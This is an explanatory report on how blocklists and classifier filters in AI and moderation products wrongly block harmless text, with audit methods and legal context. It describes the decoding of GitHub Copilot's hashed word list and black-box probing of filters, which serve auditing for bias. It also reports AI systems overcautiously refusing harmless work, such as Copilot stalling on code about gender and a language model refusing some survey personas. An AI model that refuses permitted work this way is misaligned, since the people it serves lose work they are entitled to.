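The larger Qwen3Guard produced half as many false positives as the word list and missed far less hate, which is the best evidence here that newer models can reduce both kinds of error at once. But the ordinary classifier was hardly better than the list on harmless sentences, and PolyGuard was worse.

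The comparison is somewhat unfair to word lists, because hate without hateful words is the hardest kind for a list to catch, and HurtLex is a rough list built partly by automatic translation from Italian. The comparison is also unfair to the guard models, which were designed to check requests to a chatbot. Sabadin runs a company that sells detection based on behaviour instead of vocabulary, and the other two researchers work with it, so all three have an interest in the argument. They did not test the company's product.

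PolyGuard's poor result on harmless sentences comes partly from its threshold. Sabadin and colleagues also calculated how often each model would give a random hateful sentence a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would achieve 50%. In English, the ordinary classifier scored 52% and PolyGuard scored 87%, slightly more than the larger Qwen3Guard. A deployer could therefore remove many of PolyGuard's false positives by raising the score required for blocking, a setting that word lists lack, but PolyGuard would then miss more hate.

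The improvement was much smaller in some languages. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the hateful Arabic sentences and 77% of those in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, compared with 8.6% in English. It could barely distinguish hateful sentences from harmless ones in that form of Hindi. Anyone who checked only false positives would mistake this for good treatment, because the model flagged fewer harmless sentences there than in any other language.

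Real posts that contain slurs are harder still. In their November 2026 audit, Chance and Chang compared eight systems' judgments with the majority view of people from the groups concerned. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the n-word, nearly all scored below zero.

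One of the eight, a guard model called WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and almost every hostile use. On these posts, it gave nearly the same results as a blocklist of those three slurs. WildGuard's developers designed it for conversations with chatbots, but services often reuse such models for other purposes.

The general models in the audit, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier, so today's strongest models may do better. But even those models could not satisfy everyone, because members of the groups often disagreed about these posts.

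### Dialect in recent systems

Recent audits of guard models have concentrated on slurs and group names, so there is less evidence about dialect. Hartmann and colleagues attributed between 1% and 7% of the false positives from the five services to dialect. Their datasets were not collected to study AAE, so the share could be much higher on a service where many people write in AAE.

The other recent findings come mostly from related tasks:

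- *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that detect emotions. Using labels from African Americans fluent in the dialect, it found that a popular model called SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of cases for AAE and 25% for general American English.
- *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. They were about 4% less accurate on texts in AAE and often preferred mainstream English.
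- *How AI Fails* (2025) found a consistent bias against AAE in a small test of toxic-bert, an open toxicity classifier. It argues that moving the threshold changes how many texts the classifier flags but does not remove the gap between the dialects.

A model that detects anger where there is none could plausibly make the same mistake about abuse, but these studies don't measure how often current moderation products block AAE. The 2019 finding that classifiers were up to twice as likely to flag AAE may not hold for products in 2026, but there is no good evidence that vendors have fixed the problem.

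### Running both, and correcting mistakes

Many products, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and apparently Twitch, combine a blocklist with a model. If either tool can block a text, the model can't undo the list's mistakes, and the combined false positive rate is at least as high as the worse tool's. With the English figures for HurtLex and the larger Qwen3Guard, the combined rate would be between 52.7% and 78.9%.

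A deployer could instead block a text only when both tools flag it. The false positive rate would then be at most 26.2%, but the combination would miss at least 60.7% of the hateful sentences, because it would let through everything the list missed. It might be more practical to block texts automatically for a short list of severe slurs and use other listed words only to send a text to the classifier. This wouldn't solve the problem of reclaimed slurs, but it would avoid blocking many texts that merely contain "gay" or "breast".

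Word lists still have the clear advantage that a maintainer can correct a mistake by deleting an entry. A classifier has no entries to delete or publish. What it has learned about "lesbian" is spread across millions or billions of numbers that also affect how it handles other words. Its vendor can add harmless examples and retrain it, but must then test it again to see what else has changed.

Some language models accept a written policy, which can be edited like a list but with much less predictable effects. When Chance and Chang gave their systems definitions of reclaimed and hostile use, results improved for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened for Llama 3.1. The models also tended to repeat the definitions in their explanations whichever answer they gave, so an explanation that cites the policy is weak evidence that the model applied it. WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 could not be steered this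 way.

A deployer can read a model's policy, just as it can read a public list, but the policy won't show how the model will treat a particular sentence. To find out whether a classifier or language model wrongly blocks "lesbian", someone has to send it harmless sentences containing the word and count how many it blocks.

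## How can outsiders test a list they cannot see?

Outsiders have learned about hidden lists by sending texts to a product and watching what it blocks, reading the software on their own machines, requesting records from public bodies, and working with data that the vendor shares. These methods provide different evidence. A copy of a list shows its entries but not how often they match, while a school's logs show real blocks but often not their cause.

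### Four routes to evidence

A *black-box audit* tests a system by sending it inputs and studying the outputs, without seeing how it works inside. The Markup tested Google Ads this way, and Hartmann and colleagues tested five moderation services. Anyone with an account can run such an audit to see what the product does to a given text on a given day. But testers find only the entries they think of trying. The Markup, for example, learned little about the rest of Google's list.

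People can read a list directly if the product stores it on their own machines or if the developer publishes the code. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) examines the code of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the language model GPT-2. The code contained a list of 114 profane words and a rule that replaced each match with asterisks. Readers could see that the list omitted words such as "goddamned" without guessing which words to test. Another program in the study had a list of about 5.76 million words and phrases, so even someone with a full copy would have to check a sample.

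Outsiders can use public-records laws to request records from public bodies such as school districts, but not from private vendors. These records can show blocks that real people encountered, as the logs from Albuquerque did, but usually not a false positive rate. Some of the districts that The Markup asked supplied nothing, and a district can't hand over a list that its vendor never gave it.

A vendor could answer nearly every question in this field by giving researchers the list, its history and a sample of the texts it has checked. But the vendor can refuse, or it can choose the researchers and the data, as IAS did when it tested keyword blocking with Reuters. In the European Union, approved researchers have been able since October 2025 to ask regulators to order the largest online platforms and search engines to share internal data for studies of risks to society. Most filter vendors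 are not covered by this rule.

### The Copilot list

In 2021, GitHub launched Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. That year Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found 1,170 scrambled entries in the Copilot software on users' machines.

The entries were *hashes*, short codes that a program computes from a word. The same word always gives the same code, so Copilot could check each word in a text by computing its code and looking for it in the list. GitHub therefore never had to store the words in readable form. Dolan-Gavitt recovered nearly all the words, essentially by computing codes for likely ones and looking for matches. Different words can occasionally share a code, so a match is strong evidence that a word is on the list, but not proof.

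Copilot used the list to check both what programmers wrote and what it was about to suggest, a method Dolan-Gavitt described as "really just a list of bad words". Most of the concern was about offensive terms, but *Banned*, a summary from his university, NYU Tandon, names five entries that are not insults: "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment, not to protect users.

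This is the best evidence yet about a hidden list in an AI product. It established the number of entries and the text of nearly all of them, including words a tester might never have tried. It did not show how often Copilot withheld harmless code, or from whom. The five entries would presumably cause more trouble for people writing software about elections or the Middle East than for people writing games.

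The best-known later complaints are about words for gender, which are not among those five. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, a programmer reported that Copilot stopped working on code containing "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". Another complaint came from a programmer in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic categories in the data. Elsewhere, programmers complained about names beginning with "trans", a common abbreviation for "transaction". Other users had no trouble with such words, although some of them were using Copilot's separate chat feature.

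An archived copy of the discussion contains no explanation from GitHub. In a January 2024 FAQ answer, GitHub wrote that Copilot's filters block offensive language in prompts and avoid making suggestions "in sensitive contexts", which it did not define. There, it asked people to report offensive output to a special address but did not invite reports of harmless code that the filters had blocked.

*GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?* describes a small test by a programmer trying to find out why Copilot stalled on some code. The programmer made a table of figures for five Canadian cities and began a series of nearly identical functions, each of which looked up one column. Copilot completed the functions for population, age, income and university education, but stalled on the percentages of immigrants and transgender people. To check whether it stalled because these were unusual things to look up,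 the programmer ended with a function for the percentage of data scientists, which is also unusual. Copilot completed that one without difficulty.

The data scientist function is a good control. When the programmer wrote it, "transgender individuals" already appeared a little higher in the same file, so a filter that rejected any prompt containing "transgender" should have blocked that function too. The filter may have checked only the suggestions, or the model may have learned to avoid the subject. But the test is undated and reports one attempt per function, so it can't establish which explanation is right.

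Copilot also held back suggestions for reasons unrelated to sensitive words. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) examined the June 2022 version. That version made no suggestion if the prompt had fewer than ten characters, or if anything other than closing punctuation followed the cursor on its line. A small classifier then decided whether to make a suggestion. One of its inputs was its own previous decision, so the order in which someone tested words could affect the results.

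Outsiders can no longer find out whether Copilot uses the 2021 entries by reading the code on their own machines. In November 2025 Microsoft explained that prompts pass through a GitHub server, which screens them for inappropriate language before they reach the model. Microsoft had released the code of the Copilot Chat extension earlier that year and promised to do the same for autocomplete, according to Willison (2025), but that code doesn't show what the server does. GitHub's *Application card*, its current guide to Copilot's suggestions, refers to "content filters" but mentions no word list. The 2021 entries may be gone or may be on the server. Outsiders would have to query Copilot again to see which words still cause problems.

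### Designing a sound test

A tester can isolate the effect of a word by sending pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in that word, such as "My lesbian aunt is coming to dinner" and "My Dutch aunt is coming to dinner". If the product repeatedly blocks only the first, the word "lesbian" must be triggering the block. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) uses this approach to study whether AI models write different code for different people. It keeps the prompt fixed, changes one detail about the user at a time, and includes a version with no such detail. In a filter test, that neutral version would show whether the product reacts to one group's name or to any mention of identity.

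A single pair of test sentences is weak evidence, because something else in the wording may have caused the result. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) compared how often ChatGPT refused requests from simulated users, with five personas for each identity. When the personas asked for censored information, ChatGPT refused the women significantly more often than the men. Using several personas makes it less likely that one badly worded description produced the result.

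Testing dialects takes more care, because a sentence in AAE may differ from its mainstream version in several ways. Native speakers should write both versions and confirm that they are harmless and mean the same thing. Two sets of sentence pairs would help, one that changes only the grammar ("He be driving to work" and "He usually drives to work") and one that changes everyday vocabulary. If the filter blocks one version more often than the other in the grammar set, that would point to a trained model rather than a word list.

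Testers should count every failed request, because an empty response may be the block they are looking for. Researchers who study code quality may be able to discard failures. For one of the two models in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, only 16,117 of 20,045 outputs (80.4%) were valid and made it into the final dataset. In a filter test, testers should send the same text again after a failure. A network fault will usually disappear on the second or third attempt, while a plain list will keep blocking the text.

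The analysis of matched pairs depends on the pairs whose two sentences get different results. Suppose a tester sends 200 pairs in which only one sentence contains the word "lesbian". The product treats both sentences alike in 186 pairs, blocks only the sentence with "lesbian" in 12, and blocks only the other sentence in two. If the word had no effect, each of the 14 uneven pairs would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would then occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the word probably affects what the product blocks.

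### How many texts are enough?

Matched pairs can show that a word causes blocks, but not how many of a group's harmless messages the list blocks. Measuring that requires a random sample of the harmless messages the group's members write, and even a fairly large sample can miss a serious problem.

Suppose a product blocks none of 300 randomly chosen harmless texts. If its true false positive rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no blocks, set this probability to 5%:

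(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099

If a tester submits 300 texts and none are blocked, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the block rate is below about 1%. Whenever no texts are blocked, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of texts.

| Harmless texts sent, none blocked | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Wrongful blocks per million harmless texts at that rate |
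|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |

Comparing two groups can take many more texts. If a list blocks 1% of one group's harmless texts and 5% of the other's, a tester needs about 285 texts from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 1% and 2%, the tester needs about 2,300 per group, even though one group still loses harmless texts at twice the rate of the other. An audit that finds no significant difference may have tested too few texts.

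The sample also has to include enough messages from the group being tested. Three hundred messages from a whole service might include only 15 from speakers of a minority dialect. If the product blocked none of those 15, its block rate for the dialect could still be as high as 18%.

### A word list or a classifier?

Whether a blocked word is on a list affects how easily the vendor can fix the problem. Outsiders can often rule out a simple list by testing the word in different sentences. If a product blocks "breast" in one sentence and allows it in another, it isn't using a list that blocks the word everywhere. The reordered questionnaires in *The Average Patient* similarly pointed to a classifier.

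Proving that a list exists is much harder. Suppose a product blocks a word in all 60 sentences a tester tries. A list would do that, but so would a classifier that gives the word a very large weight, as WildGuard seemed to do with slurs. By the same calculation as before, the tester can conclude only that the word triggers a block in at least about 95% of sentences like those. Repeating the same sentence doesn't help much either. A result that changes between runs is evidence against a plain list, but many classifiers also give the same answer every time.

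A language model can produce unequal refusals without a blocklist. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked several models to answer a survey on abortion stigma in the role of women from different backgrounds. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused for 75% of the women whose race was "Other", 13.1% of the Hispanic women and 8.1% of the white women. The other models never refused. The refusals included explanations, such as not wanting to promote or condone abortion, which suggests that they came from the model's training. Someone who saw only which requests failed could have suspected a list of racial terms.

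Testers should also report their sample sizes. The 13.1% refusal rate for Hispanic women comes from 16 refusals out of 122, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 20%. On its own, the gap between Hispanic and white women is weak evidence of unequal treatment. The gap for "Other" is far larger, but race was not the only trait that varied. The model also refused more often for women who were young, less educated or more religious, and some of its refusals mentioned minors.

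A report of the matched word, like the one Amazon sends to deployers, would remove much of this uncertainty.

### Products that change during a test

Blocks can disappear without an announcement. In March 2026 the moderation system on Microsoft's official Copilot Discord server blocked messages containing "Microslop", a mocking nickname for the company. Microsoft called the block a temporary measure against spam. By September people could post the word freely, as PCWPlus' *A Streisand-effektus* reported in Hungarian, so a tester who arrived then would not have detected the block. That server's filter was not a vendor's list, but entries on a vendor's list can also disappear unannounced.

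Silent updates make results hard to check. If a second team gets a different answer, the first team may have made a mistake or the vendor may have changed the product. AWS, for example, does not document a history of changes to its profanity list. Testers can at least record the date, the region, all the settings and, if they can see it, the product version, and save each complete response. They should also test the groups' sentences in mixed order. If they test African American English on Monday and mainstream English on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like a difference between dialects.

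Testers can detect changes in what is blocked during a test by sending the same small set of sentences every day. They would also be wise to finish collecting data before contacting the vendor, because Google blocked more terms and made its blocks harder to recognise after The Markup contacted it.

### The law on decoding hidden lists

Researchers who decode a list face more legal risk than those who query a product. In 2000 Eddy Jansson, in Sweden, and Matthew Skala, in Canada, worked out how Cyber Patrol, a web filter for homes and schools, encrypted its list of blocked sites. They published an essay and programs that could decode the list. The toy company Mattel, whose subsidiary made Cyber Patrol, sued them in Massachusetts for copyright infringement. Jansson and Skala settled, handed over the rights to their work and agreed to a court order against distributing it. Three people who had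 put copies on their own websites appealed, but the appeals court held that they had no standing, so it did not decide whether the decoding was lawful.

Two years later Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student, sought a ruling before studying N2H2, a filter that schools and libraries used. In earlier research he had queried filters, a method he told The Harvard Crimson was "preposterously inefficient" because it took 12 months of computer time on several machines. He asked N2H2 for its list, but the company refused. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, N2H2's licence barred buyers from even trying to reach the list.

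In *Edelman v. N2H2, Inc*, Edelman feared being sued for breaching that licence, infringing copyright, breaking a technical lock and misusing trade secrets. N2H2 had said in a financial filing, quoted by The Harvard Crimson (2002), that it would "assert all of our legal rights" if he violated the agreement or the company's proprietary rights.

The court dismissed the case in April 2003. Stearns (2003), in *Edelman v. N2H2, Inc*, ruled that Edelman had not shown an imminent injury, because he had not yet accepted the licence or done the research, and N2H2 had not sued him over it. The judge also said he did not know exactly what Edelman planned to do or publish. To find out whether the research was legal, Edelman would have had to decode the list first and risk losing the lawsuit that followed. The ruling did not make his research illegal, but Stearns saw no constitutional interest that outweighed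 N2H2's right to protect its property from an "invasive and destructive trespass".

When Edelman sued, US law already contained an exception for part of his plan. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. One of the first two exemptions, granted in 2000, covered lists of websites blocked by filtering software. It allowed a researcher to break the lock but not to give anyone else a tool for doing so, and Edelman wanted to publish his tool. The exemption also did not protect him from claims under the licence or trade secrets law.

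The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2003 with narrower wording, then let it lapse in 2006 because its supporters had not presented enough new evidence that anyone needed it. Exemptions expire unless somebody makes the case again, and few people were decoding filters by then, perhaps because of the legal risk. The exemption was for lists of websites, so it might not have helped someone decoding a word list like Copilot's.

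No current exemption replaces it. Those in force until October 2027 include one for good-faith security research, but a blocklist that wrongly contains "lesbian" is not a security flaw. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to suspend accounts, rather than from the ban on breaking digital locks.

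People who only send queries now face less risk of prosecution in the United States. In 2020 a federal court in Washington found that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination would not commit a crime under the main US computer misuse law just by breaching the sites' terms of service. The Supreme Court read that law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. A vendor can still sue a tester for breach of contract or close the tester's account, which may end the study even without a lawsuit.

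Reading code that a company has published, such as AI Dungeon's, carries little legal risk because there is no technical protection to bypass. Hashed lists like Copilot's are a harder case because a court would have to decide whether hashing counts as technical protection and whether a list of single words is original enough for copyright. US courts have also enforced licences that forbid reverse engineering, so a researcher who defeats a copyright claim could still be liable for breach of contract.

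## Who answers for a wrongful block, and how can it be contested?

A person can contest a wrongful block only if they know that it happened, know which rule and word caused it, and can reach someone who can change the rule. This practical ability is called *contestability*, and a formal right of appeal is worth little without it.

### From a block to its correction

People drop out at each of these steps, and the losses multiply. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 messages from 1,000 people. If 30% of them realise that a filter was the cause, 20% of those find out which word it matched, and 10% of those reach somebody who can change the entry, the number of useful complaints is

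1,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 6

These percentages are invented, but they show why a vendor that hears few complaints can't conclude that its list makes few mistakes. Even if a better complaints desk let everyone who knew the word reach the right person, the number of complaints would rise only to 60, because the other 940 people would still not know what to complain about.

A vendor's opaque list can cause trouble at all three steps. A user who gets a generic refusal may not realise that a filter was involved, and the author of a page blocked in a school gets no message. If the user asks the deployer for the reason, the deployer may have only a code or a true-or-false value to pass on. Even Amazon, which returns the matched word, doesn't explain why the word is on its list.

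The last step is the hardest because the user and the vendor have no dealings with each other. A customer deals with a shop, which may have bought its chatbot from a second company, which may rent the filter from the vendor. The vendor doesn't know the customer's name, has promised the customer nothing, and loses no business if the customer gives up. If the customer complains, the shop can truthfully say that it did not write the list, and the vendor that the customer is not its client.

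### Is the deployer responsible?

One answer is that the deployer should take the blame for a wrongful block, even if the vendor's blocklist caused it, because the deployer chose the product. The deployer is also the only company the user can easily reach, and it usually knows much better than the vendor who its users are and how they talk.

This is a good reason for the deployer to answer complaints and fix what it can. But blaming it for a particular entry is fair only if it could have known about the entry and done something about it. To do that, the deployer would need to know how the list matches words and how often it blocks harmless text like its own users' messages. It would also need to be told when the list changes and which word triggered each block, and have a way to exempt words. If the list is opaque, the deployer can only run tests, which can easily miss a bad entry.

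A deployer that knows its blocklist is skewed has a much weaker excuse for wrongful blocks. In 2012 a federal court in Missouri ordered the Camdenton school district to stop using its web filter as it was then set up. The filter relied on an outside list that put sites supportive of gay people under "sexuality", which the district blocked, and many sites hostile to them under "religion", which it allowed. The district had not sorted the sites, but it knew about the problem and kept blocking the "sexuality" category, offering to unblock individual sites on request. The court held that this probably violated the students' freedom of speech.

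A sensible division would make each party responsible for what it controls. The deployer would answer for choosing and configuring the filter and for dealing with users. The vendor would answer for the list's entries, for announcing changes and for correcting mistakes, and it should take more of the blame the more it prevents deployers from seeing or exempting words. Vendors can reasonably respond that no single list suits every deployer, which is a reason to let deployers make exceptions.

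### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains Europe's main rules on such disputes. It covers *intermediary services*, which carry or store information that their users provide. Among these, *hosting services* store information at a user's request, and *online platforms* are hosting services that also spread it to the public, as social networks do. Each category has more duties than the one before, according to the chapter headings reproduced by EMR (2022), a German media law institute.

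| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain restrictions on users' content in plain language, including the use of automated tools | All intermediary services |
| 15 | Report at least once a year on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | Intermediary services, except most small firms |
| 17 | Give the affected user specific reasons for a restriction | Hosting services, including platforms |
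| 20 | Run a free complaints system in which staff, not software alone, supervise decisions | Online platforms, except most small firms |
| 40 | Give approved researchers access to data | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

Article 17 is the most useful provision for someone whose post a word filter removed. The service must name the rule it relied on, explain why the post broke it, and disclose whether it used automation. The reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible. The Act doesn't expressly require the service to name the matched word, but if the filter recorded it, a notice that mentions only "hate speech" seems less precise than it could reasonably be.

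Users have won cases over restrictions that platforms failed to explain properly. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher whose account X had made harder to find. He had posted about a proposed EU law against child abuse material, and X's automated system had linked the post with child abuse itself. The court found that X had not given him proper reasons or a workable way to contact the company.

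The error rates in Article 15 are less useful for detecting disparate effects. The largest platforms must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, but not by dialect or group. If a filter works well for most German speakers but badly for Germans who write in a minority dialect, the platform could still report a good figure for German.

A vendor that only supplies a word list to a platform generally falls outside these duties, because it doesn't store or carry the user's post. The platform owes the user reasons, and Article 17 has no exception for platforms whose vendors keep their entries secret. In theory this gives platforms a reason to demand the matched word from their vendors, since a platform that received only "profanity: true" would find it hard to explain a removal.

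Most of the other blocks probably fall outside Articles 17 and 20 too. A shop's chatbot that refuses a question has not removed anything the customer published. A school that filters web pages for its pupils is not hosting those pages. YouTube must give reasons if it stops paying a video maker because of a video's content, but an advertiser that keeps its own ads off the video does not have to. Chatbots that let users publish their conversations are a harder case, because they look much more like hosting services for those pages. People who post on platforms therefore have the strongest rights, while someone whose medical question a chatbot refuses may have no right to an explanation under the Act.

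### What US law allows

US federal law gives users no general right to reasons or an appeal when a private company's filter blocks them, and it protects the companies that do the blocking. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is best known for shielding websites from liability for what their users write, but it also shields services and their users when they restrict material in good faith because they consider it obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

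Another clause protects companies that supply others with the technical means to block such material, a description that fits blocklist vendors. The clause does not explicitly require good faith. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied it to a security company whose product had blocked another firm's software. The same court set a limit in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), holding that the law does not protect a company that blocks a rival's product to suppress competition. A vendor that carelessly blocks the word "lesbian" is not trying to suppress competition, so this exception is unlikely to help the people affected.

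Discrimination law offers another way to contest a block, but a narrow one. It distinguishes intentional discrimination from *disparate impact*, in which a rule that is neutral as written harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The harm from word lists is nearly always disparate impact.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race or national origin. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue under the Title VI rules on disparate impact, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies to give this enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules. If a school's filter blocks pages in African American English more often than others,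 a parent therefore can't bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VI in court, and the federal government is unlikely to act on one.

Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025, under a state law that also covers businesses open to the public. No one has yet tested whether the rules apply to a chatbot's word filter.

Secrecy hurts people who allege intentional discrimination most when they have to prove it. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, dismissed a suit by Black and Hispanic video makers who said YouTube restricted their videos because of race. He accepted that an algorithm could discriminate in this way, but found that their comparisons with a small number of other videos fell far short of showing it. For better evidence, they would have needed to compare many more videos or examine YouTube's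 systems. But plaintiffs usually get to see a company's internal records only after their case survives a motion to dismiss.

### Appeals against Meta's slur lists

The best-documented appeals against a hidden word list concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta keeps a confidential list of slurs for each *market*, a combination of country and language. It writes these lists and applies them to its own users, so no outside vendor is involved. Users can make a final appeal to the Oversight Board, a panel set up by Meta, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. These are unusually good conditions for contesting a block. But the Board chooses which appeals it hears, so its cases can't be used to estimate how often Meta makes mistakes.

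The Oversight Board's *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023) concerns a video from two days after the February 2023 earthquakes, which killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. In it, a former member of parliament shouts at Istanbul's mayor, an opposition politician, and calls him a "servant of the British". In Turkish politics this is an old accusation of serving foreign interests, but Meta had the phrase on its slur list. The company removed the video from the pages of three independent news outlets, where it had more than 1.1 million views. It also barred one account from posting for 24 hours and another from livestreaming for three days.

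Meta told the outlets that they had broken its hate speech rules, but not that the problem was a slur. When they appealed, Meta's replies did not name the policy. The penalties had expired by the time Meta restored the posts in late March.

Moderators carried out eight initial reviews of the posts, and only two found no violation. Further checks meant to prevent mistakes also ended in removal. The Board accepted that the moderators had followed their instructions, because the phrase was on Meta's list of slurs. They were checking whether the posts contained a listed slur, but Meta's mistake was listing the phrase at all. More reviewers could not have corrected that unless one of them had been able to question the entry.

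The phrase had been on the list since at least 2021, but Meta had no record of when or why it was added, so nobody could check the original reasoning either. Meta deleted it in April 2023 after an annual audit, along with other phrases that combined "servant" with a nationality.

The same thing happened in Kenya two years later. Meta had listed "tugeges" in January 2024 as a slur against Kikuyu people, the country's largest ethnic group. Many Kenyans also use it to mock anyone who follows a politician blindly. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, Meta's software removed a comment containing the word and put a strike on the user's account, and a moderator rejected the appeal. The Board described the slur list as "essentially a banned word list", and Meta took "tugeges" off it only after the Board asked about the word. The comment reappeared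 on July 23, 2025, five months after the user posted it.

Other cases involve words that belong on a slur list but that the user was reclaiming. Meta's rules allow this if the intention is clear. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the user had said explicitly in the removed Instagram post that they wanted to take back the power of hurtful terms. Five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed the post, and three decided that it broke the rules. Meta restored it only because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Board pointed out that such a chance discovery is much less likely for posts in languages other than English, or from groups with few members on Meta's staff.

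Meta's explanation of its lists suggests why the exception often fails. In its reply to that case, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words* (2022), Meta says that if context is lacking and no exception clearly applies, "we err towards considering the content violating". Sometimes the reviewer cannot see the context, as in the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, where a moderator had to judge part of a protest poem from Argentina without access to the images that completed it.

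These mistakes have continued. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* describes a Brazilian user's September 2025 tribute to older women who had to hide their relationships. Meta removed an image that contained no slur, because two other images in the same post contained one. In June 2026, Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* acknowledged five more wrongful removals. One was a video by a Turkish-speaking gay man in Berlin who had used a slur about himself, and another told the story of a 19th-century Indian revolutionary from a Dalit community. Meta restored all five posts after the Board raised them.

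### What Meta agreed to disclose

The Board can order Meta to restore a post, but its wider recommendations are not binding. Meta has been more willing to describe its process than to reveal the words or its error rates.

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Tell users which specific rule they broke | Partly carried out |
| Publish some example slurs, including borderline ones | Declined |
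| Explain how it creates, enforces and audits the lists | Published a general description |
| Publish audits of its accuracy that people can compare across languages | Agreed in part, but had not given the Board the data |
| Consult affected groups when it audits the lists | Agreed |

The request for examples came from a 2021 case about a slur in a protest chant. Meta replied in *Colombian Protest Video* (2021) that printing such terms could itself demean people. In a May 2022 update, Meta (2022) ruled out a complete list but said it was still considering examples. The Oversight Board later recorded the recommendation as declined.

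Telling users which specific rule was applied is partly a technical problem. Meta told the Board that its systems identify the broad policy a post violated more reliably than the exact rule, so it preferred a vague but correct message to a precise one that might be wrong. That concern is reasonable for a classifier but much less convincing for a word list, because a program can report which listed word it matched. By 2023 Meta was offering more detailed notices in English and testing them in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, but this did not help the Turkish outlets.

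Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, published in August 2022, says that regional teams study how people use a word locally and how common it is on Meta's platforms. Meta has said elsewhere that these teams must examine at least 50 posts containing a word before listing it. But users can't tell from these general descriptions whether a particular word is listed.

The Board had full access to the early 2023 versions of the lists and found many entries, across markets, that were questionable as hate speech. Some members also thought that obvious slurs were missing. Some markets' lists ran to several pages, and others were much shorter. Although the Board published no count, its review is stronger evidence than any single appeal because it read the entries directly instead of relying on complaints.

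Outside scrutiny can also lead to calls for a longer list. In April 2025 the Board asked Meta to add "murzyn", a contested Polish word for Black people. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), which it updated after the ruling, Meta promises to assess the word and to involve civil society groups earlier in its annual audits. If Meta proposes significant changes, some of these groups will be able to review the lists before they are final.

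In Turkey and Kenya, the company that received the appeal also owned the list, and an outside body could question it about a single word. No comparable appeal process exists for the word lists in the main cloud AI services. A shop that forwards a customer's complaint to its cloud vendor can't demand an answer or a deadline.

### Guessing at the rule

People who don't know why a message was blocked often guess at the reason. In an early case about a post on Armenians in Azerbaijan, the Oversight Board agreed that Facebook should have removed the post because it contained a slur. But Facebook had told the user only that the post was hate speech, and the Board warned that the user could easily have thought Facebook objected to the subject or the opinion. The Board also upheld the removal of a post from South Africa, and again said Facebook should have told the user that the slur was the reason.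 A clear reason therefore also helps people whose posts were rightly removed, because they can rewrite them without the slur.

Researchers call users' own explanations of moderation decisions *folk theories*. For *Censored, suspended, shadowbanned* (2018), Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation on social media. Many had their own theories, such as that other users had reported them or that the platform was politically biased. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), Nadia Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users. Some believed that the app suppressed posts about marginalised identities, and they changed how they used it as a result. The beliefs described in both studies may be wrong, but people can silence themselves because of a false belief as effectively as a real rule would silence them.

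Explaining why a post was removed seems to help. For *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (2019), Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of losing a post. More than a third (37%) did not understand why their post was removed. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. The study didn't assign explanations at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of communities that give them.

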